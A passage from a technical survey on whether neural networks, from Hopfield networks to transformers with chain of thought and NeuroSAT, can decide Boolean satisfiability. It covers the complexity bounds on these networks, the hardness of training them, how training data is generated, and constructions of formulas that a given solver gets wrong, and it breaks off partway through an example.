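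These results apply to any network in which each update takes polynomial time, including newer designs that iterate until they reach an equilibrium. But the results concern the worst case, and Bruck and Goodman say some networks may do well on average.

### One weight that stores infinitely many circuits

A Hopfield network is built for one instance. A recurrent network can instead use the same units and weights for inputs of any length, reading them one bit at a time. With fixed precision, it is a finite automaton and cannot decide SAT. Siegelmann and Sontag study such networks with unlimited precision in *Analog Computation Via Neural Networks*. Each unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1.

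If all the weights are rational numbers, such networks have the same power as Turing machines, up to a polynomial difference in time, so in polynomial time they solve exactly the problems in P. The network can store the contents of a tape in the digits of one unit's output. Multiplying or dividing that output by the base of the digits shifts them, which corresponds to moving along the tape.

If the weights can be any real numbers, these networks solve exactly the problems in P/poly. A single irrational weight is enough. Siegelmann and Sontag write an infinite family of circuits into its base-9 digits, one circuit for each input length. A circuit with a single two-input AND gate, for example, is written 604244. The 6 opens a layer, the 0 opens a gate, 42 stands for AND, and 44 means that both inputs feed into the gate. An 8 separates one circuit from the next. For an input of n bits, the network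 shifts through the digits until it reaches the nth circuit, then simulates it. About 1,000 units are enough for any family.

The code uses only even digits so that there are gaps between the possible values. The units compute continuous functions, so their output cannot jump sharply between two nearly equal inputs. The gaps let the network read off the leading digit with limited precision.

Conversely, Siegelmann and Sontag prove that only the first O(T) digits of a weight can affect the answer within T steps, because an error in a weight grows by at most a constant factor per step. Truncating the weights to those digits gives a circuit with about T³ gates, and the digits serve as advice for inputs of a given length. A fixed network with a real weight therefore has the same power as a family of networks with different weights for each input length, and it decides SAT in polynomial time only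 if SAT is in P/poly.

Siegelmann and Sontag intend this as a model of analog computation, in which a weight might be a physical constant, such as a resistance, that nobody can measure exactly. Their networks tolerate small errors, but the errors must be smaller for longer computations. The result is therefore better evidence about what real numbers can store in principle than about any device someone could build or train.

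### One pass through a transformer

Large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes, for each position, a weighted average of the lists at other positions, with larger weights for the positions that match it best. A small ordinary network then processes the result at each position. The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the input, so a formula of 5,000 tokens goes through the same number of layers as one of 50.

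Transformers are fast to train because the computer can process all positions in parallel, but this parallelism limits what they can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single pass of a transformer with about log n bits of precision on n tokens can solve only problems in TC0, the class of threshold circuits with constant depth and polynomial size. About log n bits are just enough to tell the positions apart, for example 20 bits for a million tokens. The main step that combines all positions is averaging in the attention, and threshold gates can add n short numbers in constant depth. Since the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit also has constant depth.

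The bound is uniform, meaning that a single simple program can print the circuits for all input lengths. Such a transformer cannot decide SAT in one pass unless uniform TC0 contains all of NP. Almost nobody believes that it does, but there is still no proof that TC0 circuits cannot decide SAT. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that the bound is asymptotic, so it doesn't rule out a transformer that solves short formulas.

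Higher numerical precision or a different architecture does not help much. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC0*, extends the bound to precision far beyond what is usable in practice. According to *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026), simple linear recurrent networks such as Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, are also within TC0.

With constant precision, a single pass of a transformer provably cannot decide SAT. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a transformer uses a constant number of bits and rounds after every addition, a single pass can solve only problems in AC0, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Such circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

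SAT is at least as hard as parity. A string of n bits can be translated into a formula with variables y0, y1, ..., yn. For each bit, the formula has two clauses that make the next variable equal to the one before it if the bit is 0, and different if the bit is 1. Two more clauses make the first variable false and the last one true. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the string has an odd number of 1s, so a network that decides SAT can also be used to compute parity. Changing "equal" to "different" only flips the signs of two literals, so the translation needs almost no computation. As with finite automata, the proof uses only clauses of at most two literals and doesn't rely on NP-hardness.

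### Blank tokens and repeated layers

One way to give a transformer more power without making it write text one token at a time is to pad its input with blank tokens, which gives it more positions to compute in. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that if the number of blank tokens is polynomial in the input length n, a transformer can solve every problem in TC0 and no others. They describe TC0 problems by logical statements about positions in the input. With n^k blank tokens, each token can stand for one way of assigning positions to the k variables in such a statement, and the model evaluates all the cases at once.

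The other method is looping, in which the model applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a padded transformer with about (log n)^d repetitions solves exactly the problems in TC^d, whose threshold circuits have depth of order (log n)^d. Together, the classes for all d make up NC, the problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time bounded by a power of log n. For an input of a million tokens, log n is about 20, so d = 2 means about 400 repetitions.

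In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that what padded transformers can compute depends on precision and depth, but not on the type of attention or the width of the layers, provided each position has enough bits to be uniquely identified. With constant precision the classes are AC0 and its deeper counterparts. With log n bits they are TC0 and its deeper counterparts, and more precision adds nothing. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as workspace and looping as sequential depth, and stresses that workspace alone is not enough.

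These results do not make SAT look easier. If a looped and padded transformer of this kind decided SAT, every problem in NP would have a fast parallel algorithm. This is a stronger conclusion than P = NP, because NC lies inside P. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) notes that looped transformers can carry out any polynomial-time computation with more repetitions. They could then decide SAT if P = NP.

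### Chain of thought

A language model can also write intermediate tokens and read them before it answers, which is called chain of thought. Each new token starts another pass through all the layers, so a computation can continue for as many steps as there are tokens. The number of tokens largely determines what the model can compute.

Writing a logarithmic number of tokens adds very little. If the model writes log n tokens and each is 0 or 1, there are only n possible texts, and a shallow circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one the model would have written. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a model writing so few tokens can still compute only functions in AC0 or TC0, depending on its precision. A model that writes a number of tokens proportional to the input length can simulate any finite automaton.

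Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that with polynomially many tokens, a transformer with one fixed set of weights can solve exactly the problems in P. It simulates a Turing machine, using one token for each step to record the machine's new state, the symbol it writes, and the direction it moves. The hard part is finding which symbol the machine reads next, since the text contains the tape's history rather than its current contents. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe how attention solves this. It adds up the recorded moves to find the current square, looks for the last time the machine was there, and copies the symbol it wrote then.

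The original construction needs small changes to the standard architecture, including a form of attention that averages only over the best matches. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result that transformers with the usual softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine if they can write as much as they need.

A fixed transformer with a polynomial number of tokens can therefore decide SAT if and only if P = NP. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that if the transformer writes t tokens on an input of length n, an ordinary program can reproduce its answer in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. So if a transformer could decide SAT with n² tokens, an ordinary program could decide it in about n^4 steps.

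With different weights for each input length, the limit rises from P to P/poly. Li and colleagues prove this with a model that writes one token for each gate of a circuit. The circuit is stored in the position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position. Take the circuit for "(not x1) and x2". The encoding at position 2 stores the next gate, a NOT of token 1, and the encoding at position 3 stores the gate after that, an AND of tokens 2 and 3. If the input is 0, 1, the model looks up token 1 and writes its negation, 1. It then looks up tokens 2 and 3, which are both 1, and writes 1 as the answer. A circuit with a million gates takes a million tokens, but the model needs only a constant number of layers and constant precision.

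In these proofs, the position encodings are the advice. A long prompt can also supply advice if it is the same for all inputs of a given length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) construct a transformer that reads the description of a TC0 circuit and applies the circuit to the rest of the input, so even a single pass with fixed weights can use advice.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the extra power matters in training. One task was to compose a long sequence of permutations of five objects, a problem that is in P but that most theorists believe is outside TC0. Shallow transformers that answered directly were right about 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing among five numbers. When they learned to write out the intermediate permutations, they solved the task. This agrees with the theory, though composing permutations, unlike SAT, is easy for an ordinary computer.

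### A transformer that writes out a search

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, built a transformer that decides 3-SAT by writing out a search. It has seven layers with five attention heads each, and on the order of p² parameters for formulas with up to p variables. The search follows DPLL, a method from the 1960s that assumes a value for one variable, draws all the immediate conclusions, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

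The unsatisfiable formula from the beginning shows how this works. Its five clauses are (x1 or x2), (not x1 or x3), (not x2 or not x3), (not x1 or x2 or not x3) and (x1 or not x2 or x3). The model first sets x1 to true. The second clause then makes x3 true, and the third makes x2 false. Now every literal in the fourth clause is false, so the model writes a backtracking token and sets x1 to false. The first clause then makes x2 true, and the third makes x3 false, which makes every literal in the fifth clause false. Both values of x1 have failed, so the model writes that the formula is unsatisfiable. The trace takes about eight tokens.

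The model checks all the clauses at once. It represents each clause as a list of zeros and ones with a place for each possible literal, and it has a similar list of the literals that are not yet false. The dot product of the two lists is the number of literals in the clause that could still be true. If the number is 0, the current assignment contradicts the clause. If it is 1 and the remaining literal has no value yet, that literal has to be true. An attention head can find the clauses with the smallest numbers in one step, so the length of the trace does not depend directly on the number of clauses.

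This attention is only approximate, because softmax always gives a little weight to the other clauses. The errors add up as formulas grow, so Pan and colleagues need new weights for larger formulas, which makes their theorem non-uniform. They also compiled the construction into a working model for formulas with up to 20 variables. It gave the right answer on every formula in their 51 test sets of 2,000 formulas each. Some sets consisted of pairs of formulas that differ in a single literal, one satisfiable and the other not.

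The drawback is the length of the trace. A search that branches on every one of p variables can have almost 2^(p+1) nodes, and Pan and colleagues allow for p tokens at each, so their bound is p × 2^(p+1), or about 42 million tokens for 20 variables. On their test formulas, the longest traces stayed below 8p × 2^(0.08p), which is about 485 tokens for 20 variables, because the deductions cut off most branches early. But this expression is still exponential. At 300 variables it equals about 40 billion tokens, although experiments with at most 20 variables cannot establish that it holds for formulas that large.

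On some unsatisfiable formulas, the trace of a DPLL search is exponentially long whatever rule is used to choose the next variable. This is because the trace on an unsatisfiable formula amounts to a proof by resolution, a rule that combines two clauses into a new one, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that some unsatisfiable formulas have only exponentially long resolution proofs. The result holds even if P = NP, since it concerns one method of search and not SAT itself.

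If a model may use n² tokens, where n is the number of variables, it has 90,000 tokens for a formula with 300 variables. This budget is realistic, since *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* notes that developers often train language models for contexts of 64,000 to a million tokens. If the model could test one assignment with each token, it would test roughly one in 10^85 of the 2^300 assignments. The same budget would cover all the assignments of a formula with only 16 variables. Taking n to be the length of the formula does not change much. A hard random 3-SAT formula with 300 variables takes about 5,000 tokens in Pan and colleagues' format, so the budget would be about 25 million tokens, enough to test all the assignments of only 24 variables.

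These numbers rule out exhaustive search, but they don't prove that 90,000 tokens are too few. A 2-SAT formula with 300 variables has just as many assignments, and 2-SAT is in P. A model would need a method that settles large numbers of assignments with each step, on every 3-SAT formula. If P = NP, such a method exists and a fixed transformer could write out its steps, though that might take far more than n² tokens.

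### Many samples and outside tools

Users of language models often draw several answers and keep the best. This can help a great deal with satisfiable formulas, because a program can check each proposed assignment quickly. Suppose a model finds a satisfying assignment with probability 1 in 1,000 whenever one exists. The probability that 7,000 independent attempts on a satisfiable formula all fail is then below 1 in 1,000, so if no attempt succeeds, one can conclude with some confidence that the formula is unsatisfiable.

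The conclusion depends on the assumed success rate holding for every satisfiable formula. If the rate shrank no faster than one over a polynomial, and each attempt took polynomial time, the model would be a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for SAT, which by Adleman's theorem would put SAT in P/poly. By contrast, if a formula with 300 variables has only one satisfying assignment, a random guess finds it with probability 2^−300, and 90,000 guesses would almost certainly all miss it.

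Taking a majority vote among yes/no answers has a similar limit. It helps if the model is right more than half the time on a given formula. If the model is usually wrong, more votes make the majority more likely to be wrong.

Random choices may still help with other tasks. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) cites Xu and Sato's result that, under certain assumptions, chain of thought with random sampling has an advantage over looped models in approximate counting and generating random samples.

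Calling a tool changes the question more than sampling does. If the tool runs in polynomial time and the model calls it polynomially often, the combination is still a polynomial-time algorithm with the same limits. If the tool is an exact SAT solver with no time limit, the combination can decide every formula, but the solver does the exponential work and the model only has to pass on the formula correctly. Similarly, a model can write a search program of a few hundred tokens and have a computer run it for 2^300 steps, so once a model can run code, the number of tokens it writes no longer measures the computation used to reach the answer.

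## Whether the weights could be found by training, and which formulas a trained solver gets wrong

Even if every input length has a polynomial-size network that decides SAT, there may be no practical way to find its weights. The strength of the case against finding them depends on how long training is allowed to take.

Suppose a training program receives a length n, runs for a time polynomial in n, and with probability at least 2/3 outputs a network that correctly decides whether each formula of n bits is satisfiable. The program may start from random weights and generate its own examples. Anyone with a formula could then train a network for its length and run it on the formula. Both steps take polynomial time, so SAT would be in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input.

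We can also eliminate the wrong yes-answers. We use the trained decider to search for a satisfying assignment, fixing one variable at a time, and answer yes only if the assignment it finds makes the formula true. We then never accept an unsatisfiable formula, and we accept each satisfiable one with probability at least 2/3. RP is the class of problems that have an algorithm of this kind, so SAT, and therefore all of NP, would be in RP. RP lies inside NP, because the coin flips that lead to a yes can serve as a certificate, so the two classes would be equal. Hardly any theorist believes that. If NP ≠ RP, every polynomial-time training program fails at infinitely many lengths, whether it uses gradient descent or any other method.

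But people train a network once and then use it many times, so they might accept a very long training run. With no time limit, a program could go through every network of a given size, test each one on all formulas of n bits, and keep one that makes no mistakes. For weights of a million bits and formulas of 5,000 bits, this could take 2^1,005,000 tests, but it would find correct weights if there are any. These weights are advice, and NP ≠ RP doesn't rule out advice that decides SAT, so the only argument against such a run is the belief that SAT lies outside P/poly. The same is true of a polynomial-time run on examples that an exact solver took exponential time to label, because the examples don't depend on the formula that a user enters later and so are advice too.

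### Fitting weights to examples

Training usually means looking for weights that reproduce the labels on a fixed set of examples. Deciding whether such weights exist can be NP-complete even for a tiny network. Blum and Rivest (1988) proved this in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* for a network with n inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, where each unit compares a weighted sum with a threshold. For a single unit the problem is easy, because linear programming finds suitable weights whenever they exist.

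DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, replaced the sharp threshold in the two hidden units with a ramp that rises in a straight line and then levels off. Deciding whether any weights fit the examples remained NP-complete, though it takes only polynomial time if the number of inputs is fixed. The difficulty depends on the exact shape of the function, because with some smooth, S-shaped functions, all very artificial, a small network can fit any set of examples and the answer is always yes.

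Networks with a limited choice of weights are even harder to train. In *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely*, Doron-Arad (2024) proves that training them is NP-hard even with a single example and one hidden layer. For example, suppose the input is 1, the target output is 100, and the network adds up what its hidden units contribute. If the first unit can contribute 0 or 17, the second 0 or 26, and so on, then fitting the example means choosing numbers from a list that add up to exactly 100. This is an instance of subset sum, an NP-complete problem.

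For deep networks, Doron-Arad shows that the problem is probably not even in NP, because the numbers inside the network can grow so fast that nobody could quickly check a proposed set of weights. The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in BPP and that an unproved algebraic conjecture is true, and it uses units that multiply and divide. The paper also gives a lower bound on the running time, but that result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis and so lost its support in October 2026.

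The hardness theorems concern the worst possible combination of network and examples, and they usually require an exact fit. Engineers can choose the network, make it larger, and accept an approximate fit. Doron-Arad notes that an exact fit always exists when there are more hidden units than examples and the weights are unrestricted. Since a SAT network may have any polynomial size, the hardness of fitting a three-unit network is little evidence about whether training could find the weights of a SAT network. But fitting the examples isn't enough, because a lookup table fits them perfectly and is useless on every other formula.

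### How many examples it would take

If small SAT circuits exist, the elimination algorithm of Bshouty and colleagues (1996) can find them in randomised polynomial time with a SAT oracle. *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle* (Tamon, 2014) states that if a circuit of size s is correct for inputs of n bits, the algorithm outputs one of size at most proportional to sn + n log n. The output is larger because it is a majority vote of many candidate circuits. A vote among all remaining candidates would be exponentially large, but Fortnow and colleagues show that a vote among 36n of them drawn at random is enough. With high probability, each formula that this smaller vote gets wrong eliminates at least a third of the remaining candidates.

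There are at most 2^1,000,000 circuits that take a million bits to write down. If each example eliminates a third of the remaining circuits, then after about 1.7 million examples the algorithm will have either found a correct circuit or eliminated every candidate. That is a modest training set by current standards. The hard parts are choosing the examples and drawing random circuits that fit all the examples so far. The algorithm uses the oracle for both.

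According to Tamon, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn circuits from such counterexamples without an oracle, and there is strong cryptographic evidence that none can. The unconditional results are much weaker. In *LEARN-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds and Provability in Bounded Arithmetic*, Carmosino, Kabanets and colleagues (2021) show that for every c, there is a problem in P for which no deterministic polynomial-time learner can build correct circuits of size n(log n)^c from fewer than about log n/log log n counterexamples. This theorem is far from covering a training run that uses millions of examples and may output a network of any polynomial size.

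### Where the labels come from

Training requires formulas labelled as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. An exact solver can label them, but in the worst case it takes exponential time per formula. NeuroSAT, a learned solver from 2018, was trained on pairs labelled this way, which is feasible for small formulas. For larger ones, one option is to write a fast program that constructs formulas whose answers are known in advance.

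Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, prove that if a randomised polynomial-time program generates formulas and always labels them correctly as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, there are some formulas it can never produce, unless NP = coNP.

The proof uses the generator's coin flips as a certificate. Suppose the generator outputs a formula labeled "unsatisfiable". Anyone who has the coin flips can rerun the generator, get the same formula and label, and conclude that the formula is unsatisfiable, so the coin flips are a short proof. If the generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula, every one would have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP. So if NP ≠ coNP, some unsatisfiable formulas lack short proofs, and the generator never produces them.

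It also follows that the task of classifying the generator's output lies in both NP and coNP. Unless NP = coNP, the task is therefore not NP-hard, which makes it easier than SAT. It may still be hard, since factoring, put as a yes/no question, lies in both classes too. Yehuda and colleagues also construct an artificial NP-hard problem for which every efficient generator is nearly worthless, because the first bit of each long example it produces reveals the label with high probability.

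Another common approach labels a small set of formulas with a solver, then rewrites each one in ways that preserve the answer. The labeled formulas act as advice for the generator. If such a generator could reach every formula from polynomially many labeled formulas for each length, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level by Yap's 1983 theorem.

Yehuda and colleagues tried rewriting on another NP-complete problem, which asks whether the results of one database query always include those of another. They labelled a set of random query pairs with a theorem prover and made 99 variants of each. After training on 15 million examples, a recurrent network correctly answered 94.2 percent of new pairs made by the same method. They then tested it on all 537,477,120 pairs in which each query has two conditions. Its accuracy fell, although answering "no" every time would have been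 right for more than 90 percent of these pairs. It did worse still on 250,000 larger pairs, about half of which had the answer "yes". The network had learned to exploit some regularity in the rewriting, which a test set made the same way could not reveal. The experiment doesn't depend on NP ≠ coNP, and the same kind of flaw could occur with an easy problem.

The theorem is less damaging to networks that output assignments. A generator can pick an assignment first and then choose random clauses that it satisfies. This process can produce every satisfiable formula, each with a known solution. A network that solves every satisfiable formula also decides SAT, since it fails only on unsatisfiable ones. Its training therefore needs no unsatisfiable examples. Choosing the right examples is still a problem, because the generator may produce the most instructive formulas with only a tiny probability.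 Yehuda and colleagues exempt methods that need no labels, such as reinforcement learning, in which a program can reward the network for each assignment that works.

*Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) describes a generator that produces correctly labelled formulas without a solver, and does so orders of magnitude faster than labelling them with a solver. Training on these formulas improves the accuracy of graph neural networks, which process a formula as a network of linked variables and clauses. If the generator runs in polynomial time, its unsatisfiable formulas all have short proofs. This restriction may be acceptable for a practical tool, but good results on such formulas would not show that a network can decide SAT.

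### Checking a yes and checking a no

A trained solver may answer yes for an unsatisfiable formula or no for a satisfiable one, and a wrong yes is much easier to detect. If the solver gives an assignment with each yes, a program can check it before the answer is accepted. For a formula with 1,300 clauses of three literals, the check looks up at most 3,900 values, so such a solver need never give a wrong yes.

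If the solver outputs only yes or no, we can still test a yes by fixing the variables one by one and asking the solver again each time. For 300 variables, this takes at most 600 further questions. If the formula is unsatisfiable, either the solver will at some point answer yes for a formula but no for both versions of it with the next variable fixed, or we will reach a complete assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula. In the first case, at least one of the three answers is wrong, but we can't tell which, so the original yes may still be right.

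A wrong no also contradicts other answers, but the contradiction is hard to find. Suppose the solver answers no for a satisfiable formula. If we fixed the variables one at a time according to a satisfying assignment, we would end with a formula that is plainly true. Somewhere along the way, the solver would have to contradict itself by switching from no to yes, or else answer no to the final formula. But to follow this path we need the assignment, which the solver failed to find. With 300 variables there are 2^300 paths, and if only one assignment works, the solver's answers may look consistent on all the others.

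So an answer of "unsatisfiable" needs a proof, such as the complete search that Pan and colleagues' transformer writes out. Unless NP = coNP, for every proof system, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof. Without a proof, a network's answer of "unsatisfiable" is evidence only to the extent that the network has been right about similar formulas.

### A list that every small circuit often gets wrong

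Fortnow and colleagues' theorem gives a list of satisfiable formulas on which every small circuit makes at least one mistake. Lipton and Young (1994) had already proved in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* that there are lists, which may also contain unsatisfiable formulas, on which every small circuit makes many mistakes.

The theorem holds for any yes/no problem. Let C(n) be the size, in bits, of the smallest circuit that is right on all inputs of length n, and choose any ε above 0. If n is large enough and s is at most C(n)ε²/(3n), there is a list of s/ε² inputs, possibly with repeats, such that every circuit of size s is wrong on at least a fraction 1/2 − ε of the list. If SAT is outside P/poly, every polynomial s satisfies this bound at infinitely many lengths n.

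This example uses ε = 1/3 and assumes that 5,000-bit formulas are long enough for the theorem to apply. If deciding SAT at this length takes a circuit of at least 135 billion bits, there is a list of 9 million formulas of which every million-bit circuit gets at least 1.5 million wrong. With a small enough ε, no million-bit circuit does much better on the list than coin flips, but the list is longer and the assumption about circuit size is stronger.

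Lipton and Young prove this by treating the test as a game. One player picks a circuit of size s, the other picks an input, and the second player wins if the circuit is wrong on that input. Both may choose at random, and by John von Neumann's min-max theorem, neither is worse off for revealing their probabilities first. Suppose the first player had a distribution over circuits that gave the right answer clearly more than half the time on every input. Then a majority vote among a moderate number of these circuits would be right on all inputs, by the same counting as in Adleman's theorem. If no circuit as large as that vote is correct, no such distribution exists, so the second player must have a distribution over inputs on which every circuit of size s is wrong almost half the time. A moderately long sample of these inputs works nearly as well against all the circuits at once.

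The list works only against circuits up to the given size. A circuit about n times larger can store the answers, so no fixed list of polynomial length can serve as a test for all polynomial-size networks. The proof also doesn't give an efficient way to find the list. Lipton and Young show how to compute hard distributions of formulas, but their method uses the two alternating quantifiers of Σ2, which is far beyond what anyone can do in practice.

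### Producing a formula that a given solver gets wrong

If we know the solver, we can do much better. *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2007) shows how to use a solver to find its own mistakes. Suppose that P ≠ NP, and that a deterministic solver takes at most n^a steps on formulas of length n. Given n, a and the solver's code, the procedure outputs at most three formulas, and for infinitely many n the solver is wrong about at least one of them.

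The procedure first builds a search that uses the solver to fix a formula's variables one by one. On any formula, the search finds a satisfying assignment, reports that the solver answered no, or stops because the solver's answers contradict each other. The procedure then uses the Cook-Levin translation to turn the statement "there is a satisfiable formula of n bits for which this search finds no assignment" into a formula F, which has polynomial length because the solver runs in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, the search fails on some satisfiable formula at infinitely many lengths n, and F is satisfiable for those lengths.

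The procedure runs the search on F. If the solver answers no, it is wrong about F. If the search stops at a contradiction, the solver is wrong about one of at most three formulas. If the search succeeds, the assignment it finds encodes a satisfiable formula G on which the search must fail. The procedure then runs the search on G, which ends either in a no, which is wrong, or in a contradiction.

For randomised solvers, the condition is NP ≠ RP, and the procedure succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/n at infinitely many lengths. Choosing one of the formulas at random gives a distribution on which the solver often errs. *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* (Vereshchagin, 2011) raises the error probability to nearly 1/3, and nobody knows how to go above 1/3.

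Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009), in *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions*, study solvers that output satisfying assignments. They show that if P ≠ NP, then for any such solver that is deterministic and runs in polynomial time, there is a polynomial-time procedure that, for infinitely many input lengths, produces a formula the solver fails on and an assignment that satisfies it. Checking the assignment confirms the mistake, so there is no doubt about which formula the solver gets wrong. For randomised solvers, they assume instead that NP is not contained in BPP.

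A fixed transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens is a solver in this sense, so these theorems apply to it directly. Networks with separate weights for each length have no single finite code that the procedure could read. *Non-uniform Hardness for NP via Black-Box Adversaries* (Atserias, 2005) covers this case by assuming that SAT is outside P/poly. Under that assumption, a randomised polynomial-time program that knows only the networks' size and can query them has a non-negligible probability, at infinitely many lengths, of producing a formula they get wrong. The program runs Bshouty and colleagues' learning algorithm with the networks in place of the oracle. If the networks answered every query correctly during the run, the algorithm would learn a small circuit for SAT, which the assumption rules out.

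One could retrain a network on the formulas it gets wrong, but the theorems would also apply to the new network. The theorems don't imply that a solver errs on the formulas people want to solve. Gutfreund and colleagues construct formulas that depend on the solver, and conclude that no polynomial-time solver does well on every distribution that a polynomial-time program can generate. A solver may still do very well on one distribution, such as formulas from chip design.

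The formulas are also enormous, because F has to describe the search's whole computation, including each run of the solver. If a network performs a billion arithmetic operations on a formula, describing even one run takes billions of variables. The network, or its counterpart for longer inputs, would have to decide F before the procedure could continue.

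## Networks that answer SAT directly: results from 1985 to 2026

In 1985, John Hopfield and David Tank used a neural network to look for short round trips in the travelling salesman problem. Their network has one unit for each combination of a city and a position in the trip, so ten cities need 100 units. If the unit for "Paris, third" settles at 1, the trip visits Paris third. Hopfield and Tank chose the weights to favour short trips and to penalise states that aren't trips, such as those that visit a city twice or leave a position empty.

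They reported good trips on small examples. Wilson and Pawley (1988), in *On the stability of the Travelling Salesman Problem algorithm*, looked for a way to scale the method up to problems of real interest, and failed. They then tried to improve the algorithm, but found no satisfactory refinement. Other researchers also had trouble reproducing the original results. One difficulty is that penalties only discourage invalid states. If they are too weak, the network can settle on something that isn't a trip, and if they are too strong, it accepts almost any trip.

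Ten cities have only 181,440 different round trips, which a computer can easily check one by one, so NP-hardness doesn't explain failures at this size. Bruck and Goodman's theorem, published the same year as Wilson and Pawley's paper, makes it unlikely that any efficient design could remove all the bad stable states, but the theorem is about guarantees for problems of every size.

### NeuroSAT

In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a network called NeuroSAT on SAT. The "single bit" is each training formula's label, satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The training data includes no satisfying assignments.

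NeuroSAT represents a formula as a graph with a node for each literal and each clause. One kind of edge joins each clause to its literals, and a second kind joins each literal to its negation. The three-clause formula from the beginning, (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3), has six literal nodes and three clause nodes. Each node holds a list of 128 numbers. In each round, every clause node adds up messages from its literals and updates its list. Every literal node then does the same with messages from its clauses, and also uses its negation's list. After the last round, a small network turns each literal's list into a single number, its vote, and the average vote gives the answer.

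The network uses the same weights to compute messages throughout the graph, so once trained, it accepts formulas of any size. Renaming the variables or reordering the clauses cannot change its answer.

Selsam and colleagues wanted to stop the network from guessing the answer from crude statistics, so they trained it on pairs of formulas that differ in one literal. Their generator adds random clauses one at a time, checking the formula with the exact solver MiniSat after each, until it becomes unsatisfiable. The generator then negates one literal in the last clause, which always makes the formula satisfiable. Some assignment satisfies all the earlier clauses, and it must make every literal in the last clause false, so negating one of them makes that clause true. In the earlier five-clause example, the last clause was (x1 or not x2 or x3). Changing it to (not x1 or not x2 or x3) lets us satisfy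 the whole formula by making x2 true and the other variables false.

A formula with 40 variables has almost 200 clauses, and the two members of a pair differ in about one literal in a thousand. Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, using 26 rounds of messages. On new formulas with 40 variables, it was right 85 percent of the time, with errors on 4 percent of the unsatisfiable formulas and 27 percent of the satisfiable ones. MiniSat solves all of these formulas, typically with about ten jumps back to earlier choices and somewhat over a hundred deductions.

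The errors are lopsided because NeuroSAT searches for a satisfying assignment and answers "unsatisfiable" until it finds one. On a satisfiable formula, most literals vote "unsatisfiable" with low confidence for several rounds. If the search succeeds, nearly all of them switch to "satisfiable" with high confidence within a few rounds. The literals' lists then form two clusters, and one cluster usually contains the literals that a satisfying assignment makes true. Selsam and colleagues tried setting the literals in each cluster to true and found a satisfying assignment for 70 percent of the satisfiable formulas.

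On unsatisfiable formulas, the network keeps searching without ever reaching high confidence. Its "no" therefore means only that it has not yet found a satisfying assignment. On a test set in which half the formulas were satisfiable, about 22 percent of its "no" answers were wrong, compared with about 5 percent of its "yes" answers.

NeuroSAT solves more of the larger formulas when it runs for more rounds. On satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, it found an assignment for fewer than 10 percent after 26 rounds and for 25 percent after four times as many rounds. It solved 85 percent of 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encode problems on ten-node graphs, such as colouring, after 512 rounds. Survey propagation, a message-passing method that physicists designed by hand, did not converge to a solution by itself on any of these 4,888 formulas. Selsam and colleagues left unsatisfiable formulas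 out of this test, so the test gives no error rate for them.

These success rates also show how hard it is to infer growth from test scores. The rate falls from 70 percent at 40 variables to 25 percent at 200, even though the network runs longer on the larger formulas. Both a power of n and an exponential function fit these two points. At 10,000 variables, the success rate would be about 2 percent under the power and about 1 in 10^28 under the exponential. If attempts were independent, 50 would often be enough in the first case, but no computer could make enough in the second. More data points would narrow the range, but only for random formulas of this kind, not for the worst case.

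To see whether a network could recognise contradictions instead, Selsam and colleagues trained the same architecture on formulas in which every unsatisfiable example contained one of three small contradictions of three to nine clauses. The network classified all the test formulas correctly. They believe it had memorised the three patterns, and they found no evidence that it had learned a general method for proving unsatisfiability.

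### Two formulas that NeuroSAT cannot tell apart

Some of NeuroSAT's errors follow from its design, so no amount of training could remove them. Take the formula

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y),

which is unsatisfiable because each of the four assignments violates one clause. Compare it with

(a or not b) and (b or not c) and (c or not a) and (a or not c) and (b or not a) and (c or not b),

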